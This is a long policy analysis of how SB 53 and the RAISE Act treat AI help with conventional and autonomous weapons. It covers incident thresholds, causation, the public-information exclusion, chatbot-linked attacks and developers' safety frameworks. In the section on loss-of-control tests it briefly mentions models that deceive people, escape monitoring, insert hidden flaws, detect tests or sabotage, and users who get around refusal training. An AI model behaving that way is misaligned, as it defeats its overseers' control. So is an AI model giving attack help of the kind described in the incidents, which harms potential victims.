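The Ukrainian strikes are the only attack in the table that depends on property damage to meet a threshold. Ukraine's Security Service launched 117 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and caused $7 billion in damage. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed. Ten aircraft would still be worth $1.7 billion at the average of about $170 million implied by Ukraine's figures, but some were bombers that Russia no longer makes, so their market value and replacement cost are both hard to establish.

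If each base were a separate incident, the damage at any one of them might not exceed $1 billion under the American estimate. Meeting the property threshold would not be enough to bring a similar operation under the unsupervised-conduct clause, because pilots controlled the drones remotely and strikes on military aircraft can be lawful in war.

### What counts as a single incident

The more sensible reading is that deaths and injuries, like property damage, must arise from a single incident, but the sentence structure leaves some doubt. The words "arising from a single incident" come directly after the reference to property, so a lawyer could argue that they apply only to property damage. But the same phrase introduces the three clauses, so if it did not apply to deaths and injuries, a developer would have to assess any deaths to which its model might contribute, whatever the model had done.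 The committee's analysis also supports applying the phrase to both thresholds, because it lists them and then requires "such harm" to arise from a single incident.

The harm does not have to come directly from the weapon. In the 2017 Las Vegas concert shooting, hundreds of people suffered injuries other than gunshot or shrapnel wounds, many while escaping. Those injuries arose from the shooting, and the serious ones should count toward the casualty thresholds.

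Neither act gives a test for telling one incident from several. Insurance disputes offer a partial comparison, because many policies set limits for each "occurrence". After hijackers flew two planes into the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder and its insurers fought over whether a limit of about $3.5 billion applied once or twice. A federal appeals court held in 2003 that a jury had to decide the question if the policy did not define "occurrence". Juries later found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending largely on the policy wording each insurer had agreed to.

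New York's highest court has also developed a test for undefined terms in insurance policies. In *Appalachian Insurance Co. v. General Electric Co.* (2007), it considered how close events were in time and place and whether they belonged to one chain of causes. It held that thousands of people's exposures to asbestos, at different places over many years, were not a single occurrence. Insurance policies and safety laws have different purposes, but these factors are a reasonable guide to what people ordinarily mean by an incident.

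By that standard, the Christchurch attack was probably one incident, because the same gunman drove from one mosque to the other within minutes. The Paris attacks, by coordinated teams on one evening, also look like a single incident. Mumbai is less certain because the attackers struck several places over almost three days. Mumbai and Paris exceed the threshold either way, since more than 50 people died at one site in each city. At Christchurch, most of the dead and wounded were at the larger mosque, so the casualties there alone would also exceed it if serious injuries counted.

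Legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53, which gives a developer some basis for arguing that coordinated attacks are separate incidents. If one plan were enough to make several attacks one incident, the deleted words would have been largely unnecessary. But a court could still treat simultaneous attacks as one incident. The deletion would have an effect even then, because it keeps a bomber's monthly attacks over a year from counting as one incident.

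The single-incident requirement excludes harm spread across separate attacks, even when the total is large. Suppose a model helps 40 people who do not know one another, and each carries out an attack that kills or seriously injures three people. The total is 120 victims, more than twice the threshold, but no attack has more than three. The developer would not have to treat this as a catastrophic risk even if explosives were on the list of weapons and all 40 attackers had received help because of the same flaw in its safeguards.

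An attorney general could argue that the release of the flawed model was the single incident. That argument is weak, because the definition requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, and the model helped each attacker separately. The case for a single incident would be much stronger if one unsupervised model had planned 40 drone attacks and launched them within the same hour, because the attacks would then be one operation, even if the targets were in different cities.

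Scattered harm of this kind has already occurred. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organization, reports that the watchdog group Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism or other mass violence. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The total is above 50, but the average is only slightly more than two deaths per case, and the AI did not necessarily cause every death counted.

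The same rule is much easier to satisfy with malicious software. The NotPetya program spread through companies around the world in 2017 and caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. A court could easily treat the spread of one program as a single cyberattack, whereas people who get help with guns or bombs usually carry out separate attacks.

### How much the model must contribute

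The definitions cover only harm to which the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model will "materially contribute". Neither act defines "materially contribute", and no court is known to have interpreted it. The nearest familiar idea in American tort law is the substantial-factor test, which courts use to decide whether someone's conduct caused an injury.

In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial but does not have to be the only cause. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court called the test relatively broad and said that a contribution only has to be more than negligible or theoretical. New York uses the same term for a cause that reasonable people would regard as having produced the injury.

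"Materially contribute" seems to require about as much. English courts have used nearly the same expression since *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), in which a worker developed lung disease from two sources of dust in a foundry. His employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that source had made more than a minimal contribution to the disease. The decision shows that a contribution can be material even if it is far from being the main cause, though it does not bind American courts.

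The two tests might differ when the same harm would have happened anyway. Under California's standard jury instruction on causation, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the harm would have occurred without it. The AI acts contain no such rule. If a model's excellent advice helped an experienced chemist make a nerve agent two weeks sooner, and the chemist would otherwise have carried out the same attack two weeks later, the developer could argue that its model made no difference. An attorney general could answer that the advice helped produce the weapon that killed people, and that a contribution does not have to be indispensable.

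An attacker's decision to cause harm does not automatically break the causal connection between the model and that harm. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.* (1980), a driver had a seizure, crashed into a poorly protected road excavation and injured a worker. New York's highest court held that the driver's role did not excuse the contractor as a matter of law, because such an accident was a foreseeable result of leaving the site unprotected. Courts are more cautious about holding a defendant liable when the intervening act is a deliberate crime, but the weapons-assistance clause would have little effect if the attacker's choice always ruled out a contribution by the model.

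Under section 1427 of New York's act, as published by the State Senate, a large frontier developer may still assert that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. California's act has no such provision. The difference is probably small, because the provision does not change the definition of catastrophic risk, and a bomber and a developer can both contribute to the same deaths.

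A developer might also point to *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The Court relied partly on the fact that the companies offered the same services to everyone and had no special connection to the attack. But the federal statute in that case required knowing and substantial assistance, while the state AI laws require neither knowledge nor fault for a risk to count as catastrophic.

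QOSHE's article predicted that courts would have to work out how to determine "fault". They would do so only in a limited sense under the acts, where a judge might have to decide whether a developer should have assessed a risk or reported an incident, but would not decide whether it owed the victims money.

A model's contribution is rarely in doubt when it operates the weapon itself, and it is plainly material when the model selects the victims and orders the shots without supervision. The dispute is mainly about the help a model gives people, which can range from fixing a weapon design to correcting the grammar in a manifesto.

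### Information that is already public

The public-information exclusion applies to a model's answer if the same information is already publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. If a user asks what a nerve agent does to the body and the model repeats an encyclopedia entry, the developer does not have to count the risk from that answer. The developer could not rely on another company's chatbot giving the same answer, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model.

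The exclusion covers only information. A model that flies an armed drone does more than give information, so the exclusion does not apply, even though flight manuals are public.

The exclusion's scope depends on the words "substantially similar form". Suppose the facts needed for a weapon are spread across 30 technical books in a library, and a model combines them into a plan for one user's equipment. The plan is not public, even though the facts in it are. The committee's example supports leaving such a plan outside the exclusion. The committee contrasted a search engine that points someone to material on deadly pathogens with a frontier model that can "synthesize that information and guide a user". If the exclusion always covered synthesis of public facts, the law would not address the danger the committee described.

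Personal guidance raises the same problem. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, on the difference between finding a manual and having a "bomb-making coach". A coach can examine a failed attempt and explain what went wrong, which a manual cannot do. Advice that corrects a particular mistake is not substantially similar to a general text, even if the text contains the principle behind the correction.

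It is also unclear how easy a source must be to find. SB 1047's exclusion depended on what an ordinary person could reasonably find, but the enacted exclusion requires only public accessibility. A developer could therefore rely on an obscure archive that few attackers would discover. The developer would have a weaker case if it relied on a manual that circulates only in a private chat group, because the public cannot read it.

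The exclusion matters most for conventional weapons because so much about them is already public. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, and other experts told DW that an attacker can fairly easily find material on bombs and 3D-printed guns online without AI. Far less practical detail is public about making a nuclear weapon or dispersing a pathogen, so a model's expert answer on those subjects is more likely to include information that isn't already available.

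The exclusion for publicly available information currently seldom matters for ordinary bombs, because the weapons-assistance clause does not cover them. It could matter if a court accepted that helping a bomber can amount to the crime of murder, or if legislators added explosives to the clause. A developer would then argue that most of its model's answers repeated public material. The exclusion can already matter for a mixed weapon, such as a chlorine bomb, if the model helped only with the explosive part and its advice was in a published manual.

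### Harm caused together with other software

The definition also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This mostly repeats the main test, which requires a material contribution.

The repetition may still be useful to a developer whose model is one part of a larger product. Suppose a security company uses a frontier model to translate repair manuals and a separate, specialized program to aim its armed robots. If the aiming program fails and the robots shoot 60 people, the frontier model did not contribute to the shooting. The exclusion makes clear that the developer does not have to count that risk.

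The two tests differ slightly in that the main test concerns the developer's work with the model, including storage and deployment, while the exclusion concerns the model itself. If a hacker got in through a developer's badly protected connection to a customer's weapon and fired the weapon with other software, the deployment would have contributed to the harm. The model would not have, so the exclusion would favor the developer.

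A frontier model that chose the crowd as the target would still have made a material contribution if another program only steered the robots, because a material contribution need not be the largest one.

### Attacks in which the perpetrators used chatbots

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while preparing. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

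On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four others. Federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives.

Neither attack came close to the thresholds. Counting the attackers, the Las Vegas bombing killed or injured eight people and the Palm Springs bombing five. In both attacks, a person set off conventional explosives, so none of the three clauses would have covered them even if 60 people had died. SB 53 was not yet in force, and neither the companies nor the police published enough to show whether the chatbots ran on frontier models.

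If OpenAI's statement about the Las Vegas case is correct, the chatbot's answers closely fit the public-information exclusion, although a court would want to compare them with the public sources. There is no comparable public account of what the chatbot told Bartkus.

The car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort on November 10, 2025, was larger. The attacker, Umar un Nabi, killed himself and 11 others and injured 29, according to The Week (2026). The total of 41 is below the threshold even if every injury was serious. According to The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026), India's National Investigation Agency alleges that another member of the group, Jasir Bilal Wani, learned about explosive devices from both ChatGPT and YouTube. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* gives a similar account from sources in the agency.

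The use of YouTube would make causation hard to prove. If Wani got the same instructions from a video, the chatbot's answers may have been both publicly accessible and unnecessary. But if the chatbot solved a problem that the videos had not, its contribution could have been material. The published allegations do not show which happened.

In February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Mother Jones investigation described in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026), the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months. The article's title refers to advice on increasing casualties. If the attacker used that advice, it would be stronger evidence of a material contribution than general conversation. OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months before the shooting without alerting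 the police, according to *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz, 2026).

Although this history makes violence by that user look foreseeable, the risk was not catastrophic under the state definitions, because the attacker used guns, controlled the attack throughout and killed far fewer than 51 people. The same attack in California would not have been a reportable critical safety incident.

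The scale of harm alone is not enough for an event to qualify under the definitions. The January 2025 Palisades fire in Los Angeles killed 12 people and destroyed more than 6,800 structures, with losses far above $1 billion. DW reports that the man suspected of starting it had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire caused by a cigarette. If those were his only uses of the chatbot, it did not materially contribute to the fire. Arson by a person also falls outside all three clauses.

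Other recorded cases are mostly small. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the counterterrorism research center ICCT, identified at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Small Wars Journal (2025), using its own database of plots and attacks, found that perpetrators used AI to learn about subjects including operational security. In the Finnish town of Pirkkala, a 16-year-old wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates. That help seems unlikely to have contributed materially to the injuries.

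An established armed group is more likely than a lone attacker to exceed the thresholds. Members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers that the group had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and design explosive devices, according to DW. Boko Haram has killed more than 50 people in single attacks, so mass casualties from its future attacks are foreseeable. But the published accounts do not link a chatbot to any attack on that scale, and the weapons-assistance clause would not cover help with the group's conventional explosives.

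Experts disagree about how much difference such help makes. Dass told DW that AI may give attackers more information faster but is unlikely to make an attack more "successful" by itself. Hadley stressed that people who lack time, resources or ability can now get much further. If Dass is right, the AI's help in many of these cases would not count as a material contribution, so they would fall outside the definitions even without the casualty threshold. Hadley's account makes a material contribution more plausible for novices, who have the most to gain from AI help.

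Without waiting for an attack that meets the definition, a coalition of state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on December 3, 2026, urging them to expand safeguards against the use of their services to plan gun violence, according to the Associated Press' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). The letters followed reports linking AI chats to the Canadian shooting and to suicides in Florida and Texas. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the safeguards the prosecutors requested.

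## Which weapons developers' published safety frameworks cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set a minimum scope for frontier AI frameworks, and those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all go beyond it in some respects. Most of the five cover help for human hackers, although the laws' definition of catastrophic risk includes only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. None of the five lists conventional or autonomous weapons as a risk area.

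### From the definition to a test

Each developer decides which capabilities would make a model pose the catastrophic risk that legislators have defined. It tests new models for those capabilities and summarizes the results in the transparency report it publishes with each model. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the developer must also explain why it believes its assessments and safeguards are adequate.

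OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its obligations under SB 53 and European law. The framework sets three capability tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which include the chemical weapons named in SB 53. A model reaches the second tier when it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known chemical or biological threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

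Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that approximate the dangerous ability without requiring anyone to make a weapon. A low score can rule out a tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers other evidence, such as testing by human experts. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards.

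The strongest safeguards usually depend on the same thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for two safeguards when a model can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These are classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. xAI (2026) similarly lists filters for questions about CBRN risks. A user who asks for a nerve agent may therefore face a separate filter as well as a model trained to refuse. No framework commits its developer to filtering requests for truck bombs, so the model's training may be the only safeguard against them.

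This process never starts for explosives, because the acts do not require a threshold for help with bombs and none of the five companies' frameworks sets one.

### The current frameworks

Anthropic has two documents. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and it keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that can differ from the law, according to its December 2025 announcement of the compliance framework. OpenAI also has two, the older Preparedness Framework, which it still uses, and one it wrote for regulators.

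The other current documents are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework.

| Document | Date | Risk areas | Closest reference to conventional weapons | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Murder and assault by a model acting autonomously, under loss of control | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage |
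| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 | Hacking, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control; later also harmful manipulation | None in the list of risk areas | Left to this document by the Responsible Scaling Policy where a law sets specific thresholds |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | "Weapons development", as one field of automated research | The most severe harms, such as existential threats |
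| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | None | "Severe" harm, with no number |
| Meta, version 2 | April 8, 2026 | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | None among the listed outcomes | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm |
| xAI | June 30, 2026 | CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation | "Large-scale violence", under CBRN weapons | Severe or systemic harm |

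*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, includes those of Microsoft and Amazon. Both companies' early 2025 versions covered CBRN weapons and hacking. Microsoft's third area was advanced autonomy and Amazon's was automated AI research, so neither had a separate category for conventional weapons.

OpenAI's wording is close to that of the acts, but its figure of 50 refers only to "fatalities", whereas the acts also count serious injuries. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of severe harm and states that its framework covers catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them.

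In its voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning and expressly declines to use the statutory definition. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 60 people would be far below that level, whatever the weapon.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the harm in words, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they would count such an attack as severe. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, complained in its review of AI companies, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that the fuller frameworks companies had recently published sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

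### Where the frameworks are broader than the law

The acts' weapons-assistance clause covers help with the "creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, which may leave out help with stealing a finished one. OpenAI's description of the risk includes acquiring, distributing and using such weapons. Google DeepMind's covers the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a CBRN threat, and Anthropic's voluntary policy covers making, obtaining and deploying chemical and biological weapons. A model that helped a group steal a nerve agent from a military depot would pose a risk that all three companies describe, even if a court read the clause narrowly.

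The statutory definition does not include harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run a campaign that distorts an election. The frameworks include it largely because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four risks for developers to assess, along with CBRN weapons, loss of control and hacking. OpenAI wrote its framework to satisfy that code as well as SB 53, and xAI cites the code as its source for the term.

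These additions show that developers are willing to cover risks that California does not require them to cover, at least when another regulator asks. The European code's list of four risks also omits conventional weapons, so a company that writes one document for both sets of rules has no specific instruction from either to test whether its models would help with bombs.

Anthropic's voluntary policy includes one threshold that could cover conventional arms. It applies to AI systems that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. A model that designed a new generation of missiles could meet this threshold, but one that helped a lone attacker build a bomb would not.

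For now, Anthropic tests only for automated AI research, because it considers this easier to assess, thinks current systems are likely to be good at it, and reasons that faster AI research could soon lead to the other dangers. Testing for it is a sensible way to watch for a sudden jump in military technology. But a model could become a competent weapons engineer before it could replace Anthropic's own researchers, and this threshold would not detect that.

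xAI's wording is the most open to argument. It aims to prevent the use of its models for "weapons of mass destruction and large-scale violence", and promises heightened safeguards when a user shows intent to develop or use weapons of mass destruction, "including CBRN agents". In federal criminal law, a truck bomb is a weapon of mass destruction. A lawyer could therefore argue that xAI has promised heightened safeguards against requests for bombs.

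That reading is doubtful because the promise appears in a passage on CBRN risks, its only specific example is the synthesis of chemical warfare agents, and the accompanying tests measure help with weapons of mass destruction without mentioning explosives. Even if the promise covers bombs, it may be unenforceable under SB 53, like other voluntary commitments on risks outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

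### Where the frameworks may be narrower than the law

Meta's framework has no risk area for radiological or nuclear weapons, two of the four types of weapon listed in the statutory definition. The document appears to serve as Meta's framework under SB 53, since it provides for sending the authorities summaries of risks from internal use and for a whistleblower procedure worded much like the act's. An attorney general could ask why it omits radiological and nuclear weapons.

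Meta could answer that a developer has to plan only for foreseeable and material risks. OpenAI's framework gives that answer some support, since it concentrates safeguards on biological and chemical threats because working nuclear weapons require classified knowledge, hard-to-get material and specialized equipment. It also lists "ballistics" among the physical barriers, the document's only reference to a technology that conventional weapons share. Meta's answer would be less convincing for a dirty bomb, which needs radioactive material but no nuclear explosion.

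Meta considers a risk for its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A net new outcome is one that people cannot currently achieve with existing tools and resources unless they use general-purpose AI. This criterion helps explain why the framework does not list explosives, since attackers built truck bombs that killed more than 100 people long before general-purpose AI existed.

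Some conventional weapons could still meet this criterion, because Meta also considers who the attacker is and how much the attack costs. If a model let two untrained people build a guided missile for a few thousand dollars, the outcome could be net new even though armies have had such missiles for decades. Meta says it will include other risks that meet all four criteria, so it could add this one without changing its method.

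The same criterion could leave out an attack the acts cover. Suppose a frontier model can fly an explosive drone into a crowd without supervision, but a cheap, specialized program can too. The outcome is arguably not net new, so Meta could leave it out. The unsupervised-conduct clause has no such criterion, so it would cover the attack if the frontier model materially contributed to the deaths, even if the attacker could have used other software.

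#### How the frameworks treat a model that fires a weapon

Of the five developers, only OpenAI is known to include the acts' list of crimes by a model in its current framework. The framework places murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control, which it describes as risks from "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The acts treat these crimes separately from loss of control, so under the unsupervised-conduct clause a model can pose a catastrophic risk while doing exactly what its user ordered.

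The placement affects what OpenAI measures. Its three tiers for loss of control concern how well a model completes long projects, deceives people and escapes monitoring, with examples such as inserting hidden flaws into software and recognizing that a test is under way. If a port owner ordered an obedient model to shoot trespassers with armed robots and left it unsupervised, these tests would reveal little about the danger, because the model could shoot accurately without deceiving anyone.

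OpenAI's tests of general autonomy may rule out some weaker models, and OpenAI could argue that they are a reasonable stand-in because a model that cannot complete complicated tasks alone is unlikely to manage an armed robot. But steering a drone toward a crowd is a different skill from completing a software project, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory.

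The other companies' tests for loss of control have a similar focus. Google DeepMind looks for a model that understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. Meta focuses on whether people can evaluate a model before release and monitor it afterward. Anthropic's voluntary policy concentrates on sabotage, especially by models that AI companies use internally, and mentions that the danger might later extend to AI systems in government. These tests could help identify a model that might seize a weapon, but they are less suited to assessing a model that someone has given control of a weapon.

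Meta's rules on releases come close to addressing physical weapons. Meta publishes a new safety report when a significant change to a released model materially increases its capabilities in a risk area, and it gives "robotics control" as an example of such a change. Connecting a model to a robot could therefore lead to a new report. But a robot's ability to aim a rifle would matter in that report only if it also increased risk in one of Meta's three areas, which are hacking, chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control.

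### Before and after SB 53

Developers concentrated on CBRN weapons, hacking and autonomy before California passed SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other companies already followed. The similarity between SB 53's definition and the frameworks is therefore weak evidence that the law made companies ignore conventional weapons. Legislators may well have started from a list of dangers the industry already used.

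The frameworks have changed since then, but mostly in areas other than conventional weapons:

| Company | Before SB 53 became law | Current documents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One voluntary policy, with a threshold for all CBRN weapons | A compliance framework covering all CBRN weapons, and a voluntary policy with thresholds only for chemical and biological ones |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement | A second framework adding nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation and loss of control |
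| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | The same areas, with an additional level for less severe CBRN attacks |
| Meta | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | The same areas, plus loss of control |

Anthropic's voluntary policy has become narrower. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger protections for a new model, the relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. The corresponding threshold in version 3.4 of the policy mentions only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's compliance framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, still covers radiological and nuclear weapons. To that extent, the law may have kept a binding commitment on those weapons in place while the company narrowed its voluntary one.

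OpenAI's lower harm threshold is more relevant to conventional weapons. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework described severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Very few conventional attacks have reached that level. The new framework's figure of 50 deaths is low enough to include many bombings and several mass shootings, but OpenAI did not add a category for them. The lower figure clearly comes from legislation, because OpenAI says it wrote the document to meet legal requirements.

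Google published version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. In version 3.1, the company added a lower level for CBRN help that could result in "significant but not severe harm". This extended the framework to less harmful attacks but added no new types of weapon. An equivalent level for explosives would be easy to write, since many bombings cause harm on that scale.

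Meta's earlier framework, written after the company signed international safety commitments in May 2024, covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the current version as broader and more rigorous. The current version adds a section on loss of control, which matches a clause in SB 53. The law could explain the addition, but so could the large increase in models' capabilities over the same period.

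xAI changed its framework twice within a year. Its first SB 53 framework, which xAI (2025) published on December 31, the day before the law took effect, covered malicious use and loss of control. It stated that these risks included "but [are] not limited to" catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The June 2026 version names four risk areas and takes some of its terms from the European code. The wording of the first version would have left room for conventional weapons, and so does the second, in which xAI reserves the right to assess other risks.

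### Usage policies and system cards

Developers do address conventional weapons in their usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit the development, procurement and use of weapons, expressly including conventional ones. Anthropic's, revised in September 2025, prohibit the development of high-yield explosives as well as CBRN weapons. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic refers to its usage policy as one way it deals with harms it does not treat as catastrophic.

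A usage policy mainly binds the customer. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a bombing, the company can close the account, but the policy does not require it to find out how much the chatbot could have helped. A safety framework contains the developer's own commitments, and California and New York can penalize a large developer for not following them. A company that banned weapons work in its usage policy and then failed to enforce the ban would usually not violate SB 53 or the RAISE Act, although it might face claims under other laws.

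The two kinds of document also lead to different tests. A company checks a ban on weapons by asking the model for prohibited help and counting how often it refuses. For example, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model and the tests OpenAI ran, reported how well the model avoided unsafe answers to requests involving violent wrongdoing.

A high refusal rate is weak evidence about how much a model could help an attacker. If a model refuses 99 of 100 requests for help with a bomb, its one answer could be useless or could solve the attacker's hardest problem. Refusals also offer little protection if a user finds a way around the model's training. For chemical and biological weapons, developers therefore try to measure the model's underlying ability. Meta typically tests a version of the model without its safety measures, so that refusals do not hide that ability.

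A comparable test for explosives would remove the model's safeguards and compare what novices could design with and without its help. None of the risk areas in the frameworks requires this test, so a developer could omit it from its system card without breaking a published commitment. According to Forlini, the system cards for OpenAI's 2026 models report results under the Preparedness Framework. The categories OpenAI set for that framework in 2025 include biological and chemical weapons but not explosives or firearms.

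Companies have reason to test for biological weapons before explosives, because they have a limited number of specialists, a pandemic could kill far more people than a bomb, and much of the information about simple bombs is already public. These are weaker reasons for never testing for explosives, especially for a company that has adopted a threshold of 50 deaths. A test that found little uplift would also be useful, because it would show legislators that they could safely leave explosives off the list.

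### Enforcement and the complaint against OpenAI

Large developers must follow their own frameworks, but California does not routinely inspect them for compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

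The Midas Project, a watchdog, compared OpenAI's framework with its releases and took its complaint to the press in September 2026. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed to assess each new model in four risk areas and assign it a tier in each. The system cards for three releases since May did not mention the tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

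OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit specific legal requirements. Under the Preparedness Framework, it had given Astra the highest rating for hacking, "critical". The Midas Project answered that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

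OpenAI's framework supports both sides. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some discretion, and says that most of the tiers for loss of control may still change. But it states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it documents its assessment results in a report for each covered model. Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules but then "have to follow through".

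The missing tiers for hacking and CBRN weapons may matter less, because OpenAI published similar assessments under other names. A missing assessment of loss of control is harder to excuse. SB 53 itself requires developers to summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control. OpenAI should have summarized its assessment of that risk if it made one, and if it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework.

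The complaint is also relevant to autonomous weapons, although it does not mention them. OpenAI placed murder and assault by a model acting autonomously under loss of control. Without an assessment in that area, the public has no rating from OpenAI for the part of its framework closest to covering a model's use of a gun or an armed drone.

If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The threat of a penalty could also discourage companies from promising more than the law requires, since a watchdog can check each additional test they commit to. A developer might therefore run an explosives test privately and leave it out of its framework.

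### Carnegie's report on implementation

California could influence the frameworks without changing the definition. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that how detailed frameworks should be is one of three early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The other two are which companies the law should apply to and how officials should sort information about incidents.

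The level of detail officials require in a framework matters for autonomous weapons, which the unsupervised-conduct clause already covers, but not for help with ordinary bombs. If officials accept a general section on loss of control, a developer can satisfy them without considering a model that obeys an order to shoot. If they expect an explanation of how the developer assesses each clause, the developer would have to say whether its models can operate weapons and how it knows.

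The Carnegie report describes SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation had objected a year earlier that the law provides no systematic way to check them. The Carnegie report partly supports that criticism, since it recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

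Those recommendations may have some influence. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports under SB 53. Other contributors have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI. The report's summary does not recommend adding weapons to the definition, but stronger outside evaluators could test whether models help with explosives even if a company's framework doesn't mention it.

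## Proposals to add conventional weapons or a comparable-severity clause

As of early December 2026, no legislator in California or New York appears to have introduced a bill to add conventional weapons to the definition of catastrophic risk. Several officials and companies have called for a stronger SB 53 since the July breach at Hugging Face, but they have focused on hacking, loss of control and outside audits. Anyone who wants the two laws to cover help with bombs or armed drones would have to draft the amendment from scratch. It would need careful wording, because some definitions that cover a truck bomb would also cover much of the arms industry.

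### Four ways to widen the definition

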